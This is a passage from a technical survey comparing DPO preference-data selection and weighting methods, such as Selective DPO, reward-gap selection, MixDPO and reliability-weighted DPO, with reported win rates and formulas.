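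The proposed explanation is that difficult pairs exceed the model's capacity. With Qwen2.5 models on Argilla-7K, the best results came from keeping 64% of the data at 3 billion parameters and 81% at 14 billion. If that trend continues, much larger models would gain little from dropping difficult pairs.

Selective DPO was less successful in another group's experiments. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested it as a baseline in five setups, and in three of them its length-controlled win rate was lower than DPO's. With Llama-3-8B, Selective DPO had a length-controlled win rate of 8.9%, compared with 9.4% for DPO, although its raw win rate was higher (30.4% compared with 16.8%). Gao and colleagues acknowledge that Selective DPO favours longer responses.

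Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, recommend keeping the difficult pairs and dropping the rest. They measure the implicit reward gap with an outside model that has already been through preference training, relative to its own SFT version. They then keep the 10% of pairs with the smallest gaps, counting negative gaps as the smallest, and use these to train a different 8-billion-parameter model. The length-controlled win rates were:

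| Dataset | Smallest gaps, 10% | Random, 10% | Selective DPO, 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 18.4% | 17.5% | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 17.9% | 16.6% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 20.6% | 19.6% | 17.5% | 18.1% |
| RLHFlow | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.1% | 18.7% |

The lead over random selection is only about one point, but it appears on all four datasets. Qi and colleagues' theoretical argument, that pairs with small gaps produce large gradients, is less convincing. This is true in the model that measures the gaps, but in the model trained on the selected pairs, every weight starts at 1/2.

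Of the results in this section, these conflict most directly with those of Gao and colleagues, since both groups measure difficulty by the implicit reward of a trained model. The amount of data may explain part of the disagreement. Gao and colleagues found that keeping too small a share of easy pairs also hurts, and 10% is far below the 50% they recommend. The models that measure difficulty also differ, because Gao and colleagues score each pair with a model that was not trained on it.

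A third result suggests that both ends of the scale are poor choices. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much training on each pair would lower the loss on a validation set. Their estimate is the dot product of the pair's gradient with the average validation gradient, so it measures interference between pairs. They sorted 5,000 pairs into thirds and continued training on each third separately:

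- Pairs with the lowest influence raised the loss on a separate test set.
- Pairs with the highest influence lowered it at first and then raised it, which suggests overfitting to a narrow set of preferences.
- Pairs in the middle lowered it steadily.

Computing influence for these 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with a one-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two measures that take less compute, the implicit reward gap and the drop in a pair's loss after training on validation data, and kept pairs in the middle range of both. Training on this 50–64% of the data raised win rates against the SFT model by a relative 13.6%, averaged over several models and benchmarks. For Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, the win rate rose from 78.4% to 87.1%.

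Zhang and colleagues also found that the selected pairs differed between models, especially between model families, and concluded that a pair can help one model and harm another. Gao and colleagues report a more stable order of difficulty, but they got slightly worse results when a 3-billion-parameter model ranked the pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model.

### Close calls as demonstrations

Pang and colleagues call a pair difficult if the dataset's judge model gave its two responses similar ratings. Their definition is based on strength of preference, as in ODPO, and doesn't depend on the model being trained. When they trained Llama-3-8B on 5,000 pairs from each of three groups, performance fell as the rating gap narrowed.

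MixDPO uses close pairs for supervised fine-tuning instead of discarding them. It applies the DPO loss to pairs with a rating gap of at least 0.5, and on the other 7,387 pairs it only raises the likelihood of the chosen response. This might help because, under DPO, gradient entanglement can lower the likelihood of both responses when they are nearly alike. Fine-tuning follows only the chosen response's gradient, so that response becomes more likely, but the model learns nothing from the comparison.

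With Llama-3-8B, MixDPO raised the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 9.4% to 14.4%, but the Arena-Hard win rate fell from 20.4% to 16.6%. The result depends heavily on the gap below which a pair counts as difficult. When Pang and colleagues set this threshold at 1, the AlpacaEval win rate dropped to 6.5%, and at 1.5 it was 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses of an equal number of easy pairs would be a useful control, since fine-tuning on any good responses might have had the same effect.

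### Doubting the label

Reliability weighting reduces a pair's weight when the trained model contradicts its label. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, give each pair a reliability w, the probability that its label reports the true preference and not the reverse. If the implicit rewards assign probability p to the recorded preference, the probability of seeing that label is

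w · p + (1 − w)(1 − p)

Minimising the negative logarithm of this expression gives a pair weight of

(2w − 1) · p(1 − p) / (w · p + (1 − w)(1 − p))

With w = 1, this is DPO's weight. The weight is zero at w = 1/2 and negative for smaller w, where training pushes towards the rejected response. A pair with p = 0.2 has a weight of 0.8 in DPO, but only 0.3 if w is 0.8.

Reliability starts at 1 for every pair. After an initial DPO run, the method lowers it only for pairs whose relative margin is clearly negative, then alternates between training and updating reliability. In the language-model experiments, the cutoff was 0.85 standard deviations below zero, with the standard deviation estimated by a method robust to outliers. A pair that the reference model misranks keeps full reliability as long as its margin is larger under the trained model than under the reference model.

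Luo and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs after reversing some of the labels at random. They compared each result with DPO trained on the original labels, so 50% means equally good:

| Labels reversed | DPO | Reliability weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50.0% | 52.8% |
| 10% | 45.9% | 53.4% |
| 20% | 41.7% | 53.7% |
| 30% | 34.5% | 55.1% |

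*PLC-DPO*, the label-correcting method described earlier, did equally well, averaging 54.0% on the three noisy datasets against 54.1%.

The method achieved this even though it flagged only about 30% of the reversed labels, and at most half of the pairs it flagged had reversed labels. It also beat DPO when no labels had been artificially reversed. It may have reduced the effect of errors already in UltraFeedback, or training less on disputed pairs may help even when their labels are right.

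Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on what any such method can infer from one label. Suppose someone knows the true rewards and must decide whether a label has been reversed, with both possibilities equally likely beforehand. If the reward gap is d, the lowest achievable error rate is 1/(1 + e^|d|). For a pair on which 75% of raters would agree, this rate is 25%. A label that contradicts a good model on a close pair is therefore weak evidence of a mistake.

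### What counts as a hard pair

These methods attach the word "hard" to different quantities:

| Work | A pair is hard if | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Jang; Yuan and colleagues | the reference model ranks it badly | more weight |
| *FocalPO* | its margin has fallen far below the reference margin | less weight than in DPO |
| Pan and colleagues | a first training run gained little on it | less weight |
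| Gao and colleagues | training on other pairs leaves its DPO loss high | drop |
| Qi and colleagues | an outside trained model has a small or negative reward gap on it | keep only these |
| Pang and colleagues | a judge rated the two responses almost equally | fine-tune on the chosen response |
| Luo and colleagues | the trained model contradicts its label | less weight, or reverse |

*Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (2025) uses a reward model to estimate how much the policy could still improve on each pair, and selects the pairs with the most room for improvement. This distinguishes between pairs that are merely close calls and pairs that the policy hasn't learned. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison with Llama-3.1-8B on AlpacaEval, this measure reached 80.9%, better than training on all pairs but below their own selection. *DA-DPO* (2026), which aims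 to reduce hallucinations in models that process both images and text, sets β for each pair according to its estimated difficulty, to limit overfitting on easy pairs.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from different definitions of "easy". Suppose the chosen response is long, the rejected one is short and clearly worse, and the reference margin is −50. HyPO treats this pair as hard and gives it extra weight. Pang and colleagues would call it easy because the ratings are far apart. If other pairs also teach the model to prefer fuller answers, this pair's margin will rise quickly, so Gao and colleagues would keep it, and neither FocalPO nor reliability weighting would reduce its weight by much. All of these methods could therefore train on the pair.

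The two remedies conflict on pairs that start with a negative reference margin and whose margin then falls further during training. HyPO gives such a pair almost full weight, while FocalPO and reliability weighting reduce its weight and Selective DPO would probably drop it. HyPO's extra weight may be the only way to correct the ranking if the label is right, but it trains the model harder on the error if the label is wrong. The fall in margins on Jang's hardest held-out pairs suggests that this group could be large, though Jang used length-normalised margins. Sorting the pairs that Selective DPO drops by their reference margins would show how often the two remedies conflict.
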